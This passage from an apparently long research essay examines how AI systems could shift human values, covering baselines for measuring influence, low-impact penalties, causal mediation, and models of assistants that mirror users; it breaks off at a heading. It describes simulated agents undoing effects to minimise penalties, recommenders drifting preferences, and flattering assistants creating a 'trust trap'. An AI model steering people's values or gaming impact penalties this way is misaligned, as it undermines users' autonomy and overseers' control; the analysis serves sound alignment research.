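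The developer still has to choose a default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how preferences would develop under some trusted policy, using a rule of thumb for how they usually develop, or freezing them at their present state. Experiments can't fully check the calculation, except for effects that take only one step, because no one can observe the same person both changing and not changing. A wrong baseline makes a measurement of influence wrong, but a path-specific objective with a bad estimate of the default still removes the AI's incentive to influence preferences, as long as the estimate doesn't itself depend on what the AI does.

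Even if Dearnaley is right that nobody could compute what society would be like without a superintelligence, its developers might still be able to remove its motive for changing people by using a crude or even frozen baseline.

An AI with no motive to influence people can still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in their preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

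That last result also raises a doubt about natural preference shifts. In a world like this simulation, a random recommender itself influences people, so using one is different from having no recommender. But it at least doesn't push everyone in a direction that suits the system.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if side effects are unlikely to damage it, and their method makes an AI safe only if the parts it protects are stable. They know of no way to prove that something is stable, but they suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. They also point out that if the articles a person finds most interesting happen to be ones that radicalise her, a recommender that only tries to interest her will radicalise her anyway.

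A superintelligence would make this condition harder to meet, because its side effects would be much larger than a recommender system's and it would also change the surroundings that now pull people back.

### When the inaction begins

Research on side effects more generally has faced the same choice of baseline. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list in advance everything it should leave alone. A common solution is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline.

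Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

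R = max | P(*V* | AI on) − P(*V* | AI off) |

where *V* is one combination of values for all the measurements. An AI that took over the world would disturb a great many of them.

They need probabilities because everything an AI does, or fails to do, changes the future. In their example, an AI gives an undecided voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a very close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. But what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting. They point out that an AI's limitations make their approach easier, since the two probabilities are closer together when the AI can't foresee its effects. An AI that could foresee how each breakfast would affect each voter would have to count far more of its choices as impacts.

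Armstrong and Levinstein note another complication in a footnote. If the signal failed and the AI stayed off, its makers would notice and probably try again, so a world "without the AI" might contain it a day later. To reduce such differences between the two worlds, they suggest sealing the AI off so that people can't see whether it is running.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the world as it was when the AI started, as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start, and as it would be now if the AI had done nothing only at the latest step, after acting as it did until then. Carroll and colleagues define influence using an inaction policy that matches the second baseline, in which the AI does nothing from the start.

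The three baselines can differ widely for the same person. Suppose that at the beginning of January, Anna rates her fondness for meat at 8 out of 10. If the assistant did nothing, a vegetarian friend would lower her rating by half a point a month. With the assistant's lentils and its answers about farming, the rating falls by one point a month and reaches 2 by the end of June. The assistant must now decide what to do in July, and it receives a penalty for any difference between her rating and the baseline at the end of that month.

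| Baseline | Anna's fondness for meat at the end of July |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 8 |
| Inaction from the start | 4.5 |
| Inaction in July only | 1.5 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the assistant has a reason to bring Anna all the way back to eating meat, which means undoing her friend's influence as well as its own. Krakovna and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in a robot in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he has eaten it, the world can't return to its starting state, so the robot took the dish off the belt under two of the three penalties they tried.

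If the baseline is inaction from the start, the assistant leaves the friend's influence alone but has a reason to push Anna back up towards 4.5. The same rule would give the assistant a reason to bring back the sugar craving she asked it to help her lose. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so under several versions of the penalty the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

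Comparing the AI's action with doing nothing at the latest step avoids both problems. The AI is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to reverse it afterwards. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in the sushi and vase simulations. Because some effects are delayed, such as when a vase placed on the belt now breaks only later, they simulate what follows if the AI acts and if it does nothing, with the AI idle from then on in both cases, and compare the futures.

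This baseline has a serious weakness when applied to people's values. Each month, the assistant starts from Anna as it has already changed her and compares her with how she would be if it did nothing that month. From January to June, it is penalized for a half-point change each month. If the reward from its other work exceeds that penalty, it can continue until her fondness for meat falls to zero, because the comparison never goes back to her original rating of 8.

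Krakovna and colleagues describe a further problem, which gets worse the more people rely on an AI. If an AI driving a car along a winding road stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash. The AI is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they say such a baseline is challenging to define without reference to the particular task. In their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) likewise call a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

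An assistant that plans a few dinners can stop with little effect on Anna. If she has relied on it for years to choose her food, answer her questions and arrange to see her friends, a month without it could change what she cares about more than another month of its help would. Against this baseline, the assistant would incur no penalty for any change in her that its absence would also have caused.

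## What "society without AI" could mean, and why it may not be computable

Taking a recipe app away from Anna would leave the rest of her world much as it was. Taking away a superintelligence that runs much of that world would not, so anyone who wants to know how far it has changed people's values has to imagine a whole society without it. Dearnaley's two posts mention at least four such societies:

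- Nobody ever built AI.
- Humanity could have built AI but banned it.
- People have everything that superintelligence makes possible, but no superintelligence.
- Superintelligence exists and carefully tries not to affect what people value.

These would guide an AI quite differently. Suppose that thirty years after superintelligence arrives, clinics can safely edit an embryo to give the child a better memory, and 70 percent of people in Anna's country approve. Anna's daughter Clara is thinking of going to one. An AI built to leave human values alone would need to know how many people would have approved in a society without AI.

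### Four societies and one question

If nobody had ever built AI, the clinics probably wouldn't exist either. A pollster could still ask people about editing memory, but none of them would have seen it done. Dearnaley raises this objection to using people's values from just before superintelligence, and it applies equally to a history without superintelligence. Suppose 30 percent of these people approve. The 40-point gap between them and Clara's neighbours comes partly from everything the AI told people and partly from thirty years of meeting children with good memories. Most people would call meeting those children learning from experience, and would not want an AI to undo it.

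The description also leaves out why nobody built AI. If computers had stopped improving in 1990, people would also lack smartphones and social media, but they would have both if a few laboratories had run out of money in 2015. These two societies may have different opinions of embryo clinics.

A ban would explain why there is no AI, but Dearnaley points out that a society that imposed one would clearly be more averse than ours to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. Its people may have given up medical cures and a great deal of money for safety, and they would probably be wary of editing embryos too. If only 15 percent of them approved of embryo editing, that might mostly reflect the caution that led them to ban AI. A doctor would have the same trouble comparing heavy drinkers with people who avoid alcohol for religious reasons, since the groups differ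 in many ways besides how much they drink.

The society that has everything except superintelligence comes closest to what the AI needs, because it still has the clinics and the children. But in the real world, the AI designed the treatment, reads the embryo's genome and answers Clara's questions about living with a very good memory. If human doctors do all this instead, they must understand a treatment that no human worked out. If nobody does it, Clara gets a procedure that no one can explain to her, and she may refuse for that reason alone. Approval could be 60 percent or 20 percent, depending on which arrangement the modeler chooses.

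Dearnaley thinks the society whose AI tries to have no effect is functionally impossible to define. Once an AI exists and does anything significant, he argues, it will affect people somehow, and it will have a lot of choice about how. His example is chess programs, which are extremely simple by the standards of AI, yet their mere existence has changed people's attitudes to chess and aspects of how they play it. A grandmaster who never uses one still faces opponents who prepared with one, and a world champion can no longer claim to be the best chess player there is.

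In the same way, Clara would know that a machine existed that could outthink any child she had. She might want a better memory for her child so that the child could keep up, or she might decide there was no point. Keeping quiet wouldn't stop the AI from influencing her, because if she asked whether the treatment was safe and it declined to answer, she might take that as a warning. The inaction policy, under which an AI is present but does nothing, has the same difficulty at this scale, because people would know that the idle AI existed and what it could do. Before an AI can try to have no effect, somebody has to tell it what no effect would look like, which means choosing one of the other three societies.

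### Keeping the technology and removing the AI

Statisticians have studied a question very like the one about a society with the technology but no superintelligence. When they study mediation, they ask how much of a cause's effect is direct and how much comes through something else it changes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. In Clara's case, superintelligence corresponds to the drug and the clinics to the aspirin.

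One way to isolate the drug's own effect is to fix everyone's aspirin at the same dose, then compare patients who get the drug with patients who don't. Pearl calls the difference a *controlled* direct effect. Another way is to fix each patient's aspirin at whatever that patient would take without the drug, which gives the *natural* direct effect. The two effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect for him is zero, because he would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor sets his aspirin at a dose that lets the drug work.

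To find the aspirin's share, Pearl reverses the procedure. He imagines withholding the drug while letting each patient take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Dearnaley's society has the same structure. It has no AI, but it has the technology that AI would have produced:

V(AI absent, technology as it would be with AI)

where V is whatever value is at issue, such as approval of memory editing. Dearnaley finds this society far-fetched, but it is at least a standard kind of quantity with a definition. Courts ask about similar ones. Pearl quotes an American ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

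A definition doesn't guarantee that there is one amount of influence to remove. Here is a made-up formula, with no data behind it, for how strongly a society approves of memory editing:

V = X + 2M + 3XM

X is 1 if superintelligence is present and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if its technology is present and 0 otherwise. Talking to the AI adds 1 point, and having the clinics adds 2. Having both adds another 3, because an AI can change more minds when it is guiding couples through a treatment that is available to them. Suppose the technology arrives only when the AI does, so that M = X.

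| | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0 | 2 |
| Superintelligence | 1 | 6 |

When superintelligence arrives, society's score goes from 0 to 6, so the total effect is 6. A society with the AI's technology but no AI scores 2, so the AI's direct effect is 6 − 2 = 4. But if people had only the old technology, adding the AI would raise the score from 0 to 1, which makes its direct effect 1. Both numbers are equally correct measures of how much the AI itself changed people's values, apart from its technology. The technology's share is the rest of the 6, which is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) gives both splits in general form.

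The term 3XM causes the trouble. Without it, the AI's direct effect would be 1 whichever technology people had, and an AI could subtract 1 just as a sailor corrects for the boat's velocity. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up this simply in linear models, where each cause contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. There is little reason to expect human values to work like that. For example, people's willingness to take a superintelligence's advice on embryos surely depends on whether they have a clinic to go to.

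One can at least report the extra 3 points separately. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes a scheme by VanderWeele that splits a total effect into four parts, one of which is due to interaction and mediation together. In the example, that part is the 3 points. Separating them makes the breakdown clearer, but an AI instructed to remove its own influence still needs someone to tell it whether those points count as its influence.

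The routes can also work against each other. Pearl recalls a classic example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage clots, so its total effect could be small even if its direct effect is not. Similarly, conversations with an AI might make people more doubtful about memory editing, while the AI's clinics make it popular. The AI would then seem to have changed very little compared with a society that never built AI, but a good deal compared with one that kept the clinics without the conversations.

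### What an experiment could fill in

We would observe only two cells of the table, the old technology without superintelligence and the new technology with it. An experimenter can sometimes fill in the others. In Pearl's medical example, randomly assigning both the drug and the aspirin would show how people do on every combination.

To calculate the natural effects, a researcher would also have to know how much aspirin a patient would take with the drug, and then see how the same patient does on that much aspirin without the drug. Pearl explains that this would mean testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible. Researchers usually rely instead on an assumption called cross-world independence, which is roughly that how a patient would respond to a given dose of aspirin in one condition is unrelated to how much aspirin the patient would take in the other.

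*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls such assumptions untestable, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this one "fundamentally metaphysical" because no experiment could ever confirm it. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a practical example in which it is false. It could easily be false for Clara's neighbours too, because the couples an AI would have guided to a clinic are probably not typical in how having an edited child would affect them.

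Some methods avoid the assumption. Andrews and Didelez discuss calculating upper and lower bounds that don't rely on it, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands* reviews alternative definitions that still let researchers study the separate routes. For a whole society, the simplest way would be to choose the technology directly, by giving the clinics to a country that has no AI, waiting thirty years and asking people what they think. This controlled comparison would not require knowing what each couple would have done in another world.

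So the theory of mediation does not show that Dearnaley's society is impossible. The harder problem is that, in practice, a superintelligence's technology may be difficult to separate from the superintelligence. People can take aspirin whether or not they have taken the drug. But if the AI redesigns the treatment for every embryo, or if people's brain implants run on it, then removing the AI removes the technology too. For such technology, the cell that holds a 2 in the table describes a situation that could not exist, so no method can estimate its value.

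### Nobody is left untreated

A few towns that did without superintelligence might not work as a control group, because its use elsewhere could still affect them. An ordinary experiment assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call such effects *interference between units*. When they occur, the untreated group no longer shows what life would be like without the treatment.

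Social media gives an idea of how large the error can be. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers designed the questions so that students did best by answering truthfully.

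Then they asked users to value a situation in which every participating student at the university, including themselves, had to switch off the app. On average, users no longer wanted compensation and would instead have paid $24 to make this happen for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the app's presence on campus.

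The questions differ only in what they take "without TikTok" to mean. Let *u*(1, *N*) be how well off a student is when using the app while a fraction *N* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *N*) how well off the student is without it. Ignoring the price, the two comparisons are:

one student gives it up: *u*(1, *N*) − *u*(0, *N*)

the app does not exist: *u*(1, *N*) − *u*(0, 0)

Standard studies measure the first expression, which treats a student who quits alone as if she lived in a world without the app, even though her friends still use it and talk about things she has missed. For TikTok, the first expression gives +$55 and the second gives −$24. The $79 difference is how much the students thought being left out would cost them.

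An app can affect people who don't use it, so their lives don't show what life without it would be like. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that 83 percent of students who did not use TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off across campus, as would 56 percent of those who did not use Instagram. Users who wished the apps didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

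The study has limits. Only 57 percent of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to see the apps go. The researchers said that the campus-wide switch-off would happen only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that it had about a 45 percent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app, which suggests that disbelief did not produce the result. The study also asked students to put a price on an app and did not measure whether the app had changed their values. Still, it shows that an answer can change sign depending on what "without" means.

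The same researchers found no such trap for navigation apps, and only 5 percent of people said they would prefer a world without them. Interference is therefore worse for some technologies than for others. If people used a superintelligence only for navigation, those who declined to use it might be a reasonable control group.

Memory editing looks more like Instagram. Suppose Clara's town has given up superintelligence and its clinics, but half the children in the next town can memorise a textbook in an evening. Parents in Clara's town would be thinking about university places and jobs, and fear for their own children might lead them to favour editing or to hate it. Either way, researchers would be measuring the effects of being left behind by superintelligence.

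Researchers often deal with interference by treating whole schools or villages, so that people who affect one another are in the same group. For a superintelligence, the group would have to be a society that does not trade with, travel to or hear about the rest of the world. No existing country is close to that isolated, and a country that chose to be would resemble the society that banned AI, because its people would be more cautious than most.

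### Errors that grow

There would be no society without AI to observe, so the AI would have to calculate what one would be like. Dearnaley doubts that it could do this for more than a short period, because he thinks cultural change is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a scandal at one embryo clinic leads one country to outlaw memory editing, and its neighbours copy the law. If the newspaper that broke the story had gone bankrupt a month earlier, public opinion might have moved in the opposite direction over the next thirty years. A small error in simulating the newspaper's finances could therefore lead the AI to predict the wrong values for the next generation.

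If a forecast starts with a small error ε, the error after a time *t* is roughly

error = ε · e^(*t*/τ)

where e is about 2.72 and τ, the *Lyapunov time*, is how long an error takes to grow by that factor. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

*t* = τ · ln(Δ/ε)

Better data reduces ε, but the length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so starting data a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times. If errors about a society's attitudes grew by a factor of 2.72 every three years, that would be about 21 more years. A superintelligence would presumably have much better data and models than anyone has now, but it would need another thousandfold improvement in accuracy for every further 21 years.

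How much this matters depends on τ, which Dearnaley doesn't estimate for human values. If τ were three years, a thirty-year baseline would require extraordinary accuracy, but if it were fifty, the problem would hardly arise for Clara. As evidence that societies are chaotic, he notes that fashions come back but never repeat exactly. This is weak evidence, since fashions might fail to repeat simply because circumstances have changed. Some values also seem to resist small disturbances. For example, we can know without a simulation that parents in every version of history would want their children to survive. Approval of memory editing is less clearly one of these values, because people have no long-established habits to return to.

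Errors in a calculated baseline are harder to correct than errors in a weather forecast. Weather forecasters feed new measurements into their models every day, so an error made on Monday need not survive until Friday. No one can take measurements of a society without AI after its history separates from the real one, so every error remains and grows. Thirty years after superintelligence arrives, the baseline is a thirty-year forecast that no one has been able to check.

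### The cost of simulating a superintelligence

Dearnaley's other argument about computing is that a simulation predicting how a society with superintelligence will develop cannot run much faster than real life on the same computing power. The simulation would have to include the decisions and discoveries that the society's superintelligences will make. If a program could accurately do all of a superintelligence's thinking with less computing power, people would use that program as their superintelligence, and predicting it would be as hard as before.

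This seems right about predicting every decision, but an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat Clara without being able to predict any of its moves. Similarly, people might be confident that an aligned superintelligence will leave them satisfied with their lives. But to calculate a baseline for values, we have to know which of the many satisfying ways of living people would have ended up with, and this could depend on individual decisions.

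The argument also applies only to societies that contain a superintelligence. Dearnaley notes that a society without one is easier to simulate, since it has less computing power than the society simulating it. A history in which nobody built AI, or humanity banned it, would still include billions of people and their inventions, but no mind more capable than the one running the calculation. A society whose AI tries to have no effect isn't easier to simulate in this way, because working out what the AI would refrain from doing requires simulating the AI.

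The society with the technology but no AI falls between the others in how hard it is to calculate. A simulation could copy the real list of inventions, year by year, without including the superintelligence that made them. But what a superintelligence invents depends partly on what people ask for, and people in the simulated society would gradually come to want different things. Either they keep receiving inventions suited to people in the real society, or the simulation has to work out what a superintelligence would have invented for them. So the societies that are easiest to calculate are the ones without the clinics, whose people have the least to say about Clara's decision.

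### A range instead of a forecast

Predicting a range of possible histories may be enough, without predicting one exact history. Meteorologists know the range of rainfall to expect in a typical spring, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year. An AI might likewise simulate a thousand societies without it, each starting from slightly different conditions, and find out how their values are distributed. Small errors would matter less because many would average out across the simulations.

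Dearnaley sketches something like this himself. He would start the simulations just before superintelligence and make tiny random changes to each. He would discard those that end in catastrophe and let the others judge one another's values. Each society would tend to prefer its own, but those preferences should average out, leaving the most widely approved values. He notes, however, that if the method is a good one, the simulated societies may adopt it too. They would then become more and more alike, and an AI that consulted all thousand of them would get much the same opinion from each. To prevent this, the AI would have to stipulate that nobody in the simulations thinks of the method.

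A range would be useful for some purposes. Suppose that in 90 percent of the simulated societies, between 15 and 85 percent of people approve of memory editing after thirty years. If real approval were 99 percent and objectors were afraid to speak, we would have good reason to suspect the AI's influence. In the made-up formula above, the AI's direct effect is 4 or 1 depending on the technology. Both are above zero, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the AI moved people towards editing.

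An AI that wanted to leave people's values alone could bring approval to 20 percent or to 80 percent and stay within the simulated range, so it would still have to choose between two very different societies. The range would probably also widen over time as the simulated histories diverged, so the baseline would restrict the AI least after several decades, when the AI had had the longest time to influence people.

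An AI that aimed for the average of the simulated societies might steer people toward a state that no society would reach. Suppose half of the simulated societies outlaw memory editing and treat it as a disgrace, while the other half regard it much as people now regard vaccination. The average would be 50 percent approval, which describes neither half, and the AI would have to interfere constantly to hold people there for decades.

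Drawing one of the thousand societies by lot and steering people towards its values would be an even stranger solution. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an AI influences people if it changes the probabilities of the paths their values might take. An AI that drew lots fairly and steered people accurately would leave those probabilities unchanged, so it would count as having no influence, even though it had picked everyone's values in advance and then brought them about.

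These difficulties matter mainly to a developer who wants people's values to end up where they would have been without the AI. A developer who only wants to remove the AI's motive for changing people can use path-specific objectives with a crude default.

### Why the baseline should count at all

Even if somebody solved all these problems and could calculate exactly what Clara's neighbours would have thought without superintelligence, other people and institutions would still have influenced those views. Fertility clinics would have advertised. A government worried about falling behind a rival might have run a campaign for cleverer children, and preachers might have told parents that editing an embryo was a sin. Dearnaley mentions societies that have used guilt and the fear of eternal torture to make people's values conform. An AI that restored the baseline would have to treat government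 propaganda as part of people's own development and its own honest advice as interference.

One could also remove the propaganda from the baseline, and then the advertising, but it is hard to know where to stop, because schools and parents shape values too. Dearnaley suggests that the nearest thing to a unique answer would be people raised in the habitat humans evolved for, in a band of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. But those people would have had no opinion on embryo clinics, and he adds that such bands differed a lot from one another.

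The study of social media suggests another reason for doubt. People can end up in situations most of them would pay to leave, even with no AI persuading them to stay. Suppose parents care about memory mainly because the best university places go to the children who remember most. If every couple edits its embryos, no child gets ahead, but a couple that refuses alone puts its child at a disadvantage. A society with clinics and no superintelligence could reach 80 percent approval in this way while most parents wished the clinics had never opened. Helping them agree to stop would move them away from the baseline, so an AI would have to leave them in this situation to count as neutral.

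The baseline is easier to defend as a measure of responsibility. A court that awards damages asks how the injured person would have fared without the accident, whether or not her earlier life was good. Similarly, a comparison with a society without AI could show what an AI's makers are responsible for. It could separate the effects of the machine they built, which talks to every parent, from those of the government's campaign for cleverer children, which they did not write. A rough estimate may be enough for this purpose, since courts also rely on them. But the comparison would only show who had caused a change in people's values, not whether to reverse it.

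A defender of the baseline might also say that ordinary influences are safer because there are many of them. The clinic, the government and the preacher want different things from Clara, and she can use their disagreements to her advantage, whereas a superintelligence might be the only influence that mattered. This is a serious worry, but it is about how much influence one source should have, so it would apply just as strongly to a society without AI in which a single government controlled every newspaper. A society in which many AIs disagreed with one another in public would avoid it.

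A calculation of what people would have thought without superintelligence might show that only 30 percent would have approved of Clara's choice. She could fairly reply that those people had never met a child with an edited memory, and that a bishop had frightened half of them. They might say that she has spent thirty years taking advice from something that can talk anyone into anything. To judge between them, we would have to know how each side formed its opinion and whether it could have questioned what it heard.

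## What happens when human values and the AI that follows them shape each other

The machine that advised Clara for thirty years kept learning her values and adjusting what it offered her, which in turn changed her values. Experiments on persuasion measure only the AI's effect on the person. Over decades the person also affects the AI, and small changes on both sides could cancel out or build on one another. Nobody can observe this with a superintelligence, so researchers rely mostly on mathematical models and some records of how people use current chatbots.

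### An assistant that mirrors its user

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They describe each person by three quantities:

- *V* is what the person values.
- *M* is the assistant's model of those values, which it learns from the person.
- *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best in their present circumstances.

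In the simulations, each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but one number, such as Anna's readiness to live without meat, is enough to show how the model works. Meat is slowly becoming scarcer in her country, so *E* rises. Her assistant has no view on this and plans her dinners around what she has liked so far.

At each step, the assistant closes a fraction *l* of the gap between its model and Anna's values. Anna's own experience, such as high prices at the butcher's, closes a fraction *w* of the gap between her values and *E*. Using the assistant also draws her towards its picture of her, which closes a fraction *a* of the gap between the two. Leaving out her friends and her random changes of mind, the rules are

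change in *M* = *l* (*V* − *M*)

change in *V* = *w* (*E* − *V*) + *a* (*M* − *V*)

Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength" but accept that it could be seen as a kind of AI influence, and "pull" is a plainer name for it.

Suppose *E* rises by the same amount *v* at every step. Eventually *V* and *M* rise at that speed too, each some distance behind. For *M* to keep up, *l* (*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the assistant is *v*/*l* behind Anna. Her experience then has to move her forward by *v* and also make up for the assistant's backward pull of *a* · *v*/*l*. Her lag behind her circumstances is therefore

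*E* − *V* = *v* (*a* + *l*) / (*l w*)

The model's default settings are *l* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step, which give these lags:

| Assistant's pull, *a* | Anna's lag behind her circumstances | Assistant's lag behind Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

An assistant that only copies a person's tastes can still slow changes in them. Anna lags a little even with no pull, because learning takes time. A pull of 0.1 doubles her lag, and a pull of 0.5 makes it six times as large. The assistant plans dinners for the tastes she had about ten steps ago, and those dinners reinforce her old tastes.

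An assistant that learns faster does less harm. If it updated its model completely at every step (*l* = 1), Anna's lag at a pull of 0.5 would fall from 0.24 to 0.06. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such rapid adjustment could cause unwanted oscillations in practice. Their formula assumes that circumstances keep moving in one direction, but in their simulations each small step of drift goes in a random direction, so circumstances partly retrace their path and people fall less far behind.

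They also simulated sudden changes, such as a technological breakthrough that makes old habits useless. The stronger the pull, the longer people took to regain 90 percent of their earlier well-being, and recovery became much slower when the pull was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1. In one run, they moved *E* by 1.5 at step 30 and followed two populations until step 150. The population with a pull of 0.1 soon recovered, but the one with a pull of 0.5, which they describe as trapped, was still poorly matched to the new *E* at the end.

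"Slow" would be more accurate, because the paper's appendix proves that every such gap eventually closes. According to its equations, at the default settings, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.72 in about 20 steps with no pull, 46 steps with a pull of 0.1 and 128 steps with a pull of 0.5. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, when about 37 percent of the gap would still remain with a pull of 0.5. If someone's circumstances change again before the gap closes, it may not matter much to them that it would have closed eventually.

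Anna might not notice that anything was wrong. In the model, people decide whether to use the assistant by how well it matches them, and ignore how well either of them matches the world. The probability of use is

P(use) = exp(−5 (*V* − *M*)²)

Under steady drift, the assistant is 0.02 behind Anna however strong its pull is, so this probability is 99.8 percent in every row of the table. Her assistant can agree with her about nearly everything even when she is far behind her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap* and point out that a flattering assistant would make it harder to escape.

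The simulations illustrate the trap better than they test it. In the basic model, how likely Anna is to use the assistant affects how well she does, but the pull stays the same even if she stops using it, so high trust can't be what causes her lag. Her friends don't help either when everyone faces the same circumstances. Their assistants hold them back too, so the model's population moves at the same average speed however closely people are connected.

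All these results depend on the pull towards a person's own past, and nobody has measured that pull. The persuasion experiments instead measured movement towards positions that researchers had chosen. If the pull is close to zero in real life, the extra lag disappears.

Tomašev and colleagues also assume in their model that moving towards *E* is good for people, though they acknowledge that this could be wrong. If a society were drifting towards persecution, an assistant that kept people attached to their old values might protect them. Their proposed remedy, which depends on the same assumption, is for the assistant to weaken its pull whenever a person is far from *E*. To do this, the assistant would have to estimate which values would suit that person, which requires a judgement about what they ought to care about.

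### When circumstances follow the AI

In the basic model, meat becomes scarce for reasons that have nothing to do with Anna or her assistant. In one extension, Tomašev and colleagues let institutions gradually adapt to the population's average values. When institutions adapt at a rate of 0.05, the whole society, including its circumstances, moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The fraction falls to a third at a rate of 0.1 and a seventh at 0.5. People adapt slowly to their institutions, and the institutions progress more slowly because people have not adapted. The researchers call this effect "double stagnation".

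In another extension, the assistant filters what people learn about the world. If half of what Anna believes about her circumstances comes from the assistant's model of her, her lag at a pull of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

A superintelligence would probably go further than filtering. It might run the farms and raise as many animals as it expected people to want to eat, in which case the circumstances would follow the AI's model. The following extension shows what could happen then. It does not come from Tomašev and colleagues, and it has no data behind it. Anna stands for everyone, the outside drift is gone, and there is one new rule:

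change in *E* = *k* (*M* − *E*)

Anna now follows her circumstances and her assistant, the assistant follows Anna, and the circumstances follow the assistant. Nothing outside this circle affects any of them. The three quantities meet at a common value, which is a weighted average of their starting points. The weights for *V*, *M* and *E* are

1 : (*a* + *w*)/*l* : *w*/*k*

These weights follow from the rules because the sum *V* + *M* (*a* + *w*)/*l* + *E w*/*k* never changes. The changes that the three rules make to it cancel out. At *a* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, with the other settings as before, the weights are 1 : 1.5 : 1. Anna's starting values count for about 29 percent of the result, the assistant's starting model for about 43 percent, and the starting circumstances for about 29 percent.

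Suppose that on some open-ended scale Anna's readiness to live without meat is 3. The assistant has correctly modelled it as 3, and her circumstances call for 10. In the basic model, with no further drift, she would eventually reach 10. In this one, everything settles at

(1 × 3 + 1.5 × 3 + 1 × 10) / 3.5 = 5

The farms adapt to Anna before she has finished adapting to the shortage. With a pull of 0.5, everything settles at about 3.9.

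Once there, Anna does perfectly by the model's standards. Her values suit her circumstances, the assistant matches her exactly, and she trusts it completely. The same would be true at 3 or at 10, because the model scores only the gaps between the three quantities. Similarly, the AI's objective in Dearnaley's argument doesn't determine which values people end up with.

Nothing holds the common value in place, either. Suppose random events push Anna's values up or down by about 0.1 at each step. In the basic model, her circumstances would keep pulling her values back. Here, each push permanently moves the common value by 29 percent of the push's size, and the next push starts from there. The common value's typical distance from where it started grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. It is about 0.29 after 100 steps and 2.9 after 10,000.

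This matters more with many values than with one. A random walk along a line or across a plane keeps coming back near its starting point, but in three or more dimensions it eventually leaves for good. Dearnaley mainly fears this kind of drift, in which most people at each stage might approve of the next small change, but people today would reject the end result. He puts the chance of something like this at roughly 50 percent, which is a personal estimate and not the result of a model.

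The unlimited wandering depends on the extreme assumption that circumstances depend only on the AI. Suppose they also respond very slightly to a fixed fact, such as how much protein a human body needs, closing 0.1 percent of the remaining distance at each step. The common value is then always drawn back toward the point that fits this fact, though covering most of the distance takes about 3,500 steps. With the same random pushes, it would typically be about 1.2 from that point, however long the process ran.

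So even a weak outside constraint makes a great difference over a long enough time. Whether human values would wander under a superintelligence depends partly on how many such constraints it would leave alone. Bodily needs are the obvious ones to expect it to leave, but Dearnaley expects drugs and genetic engineering to make even those adjustable.

### What a feedback loop can do

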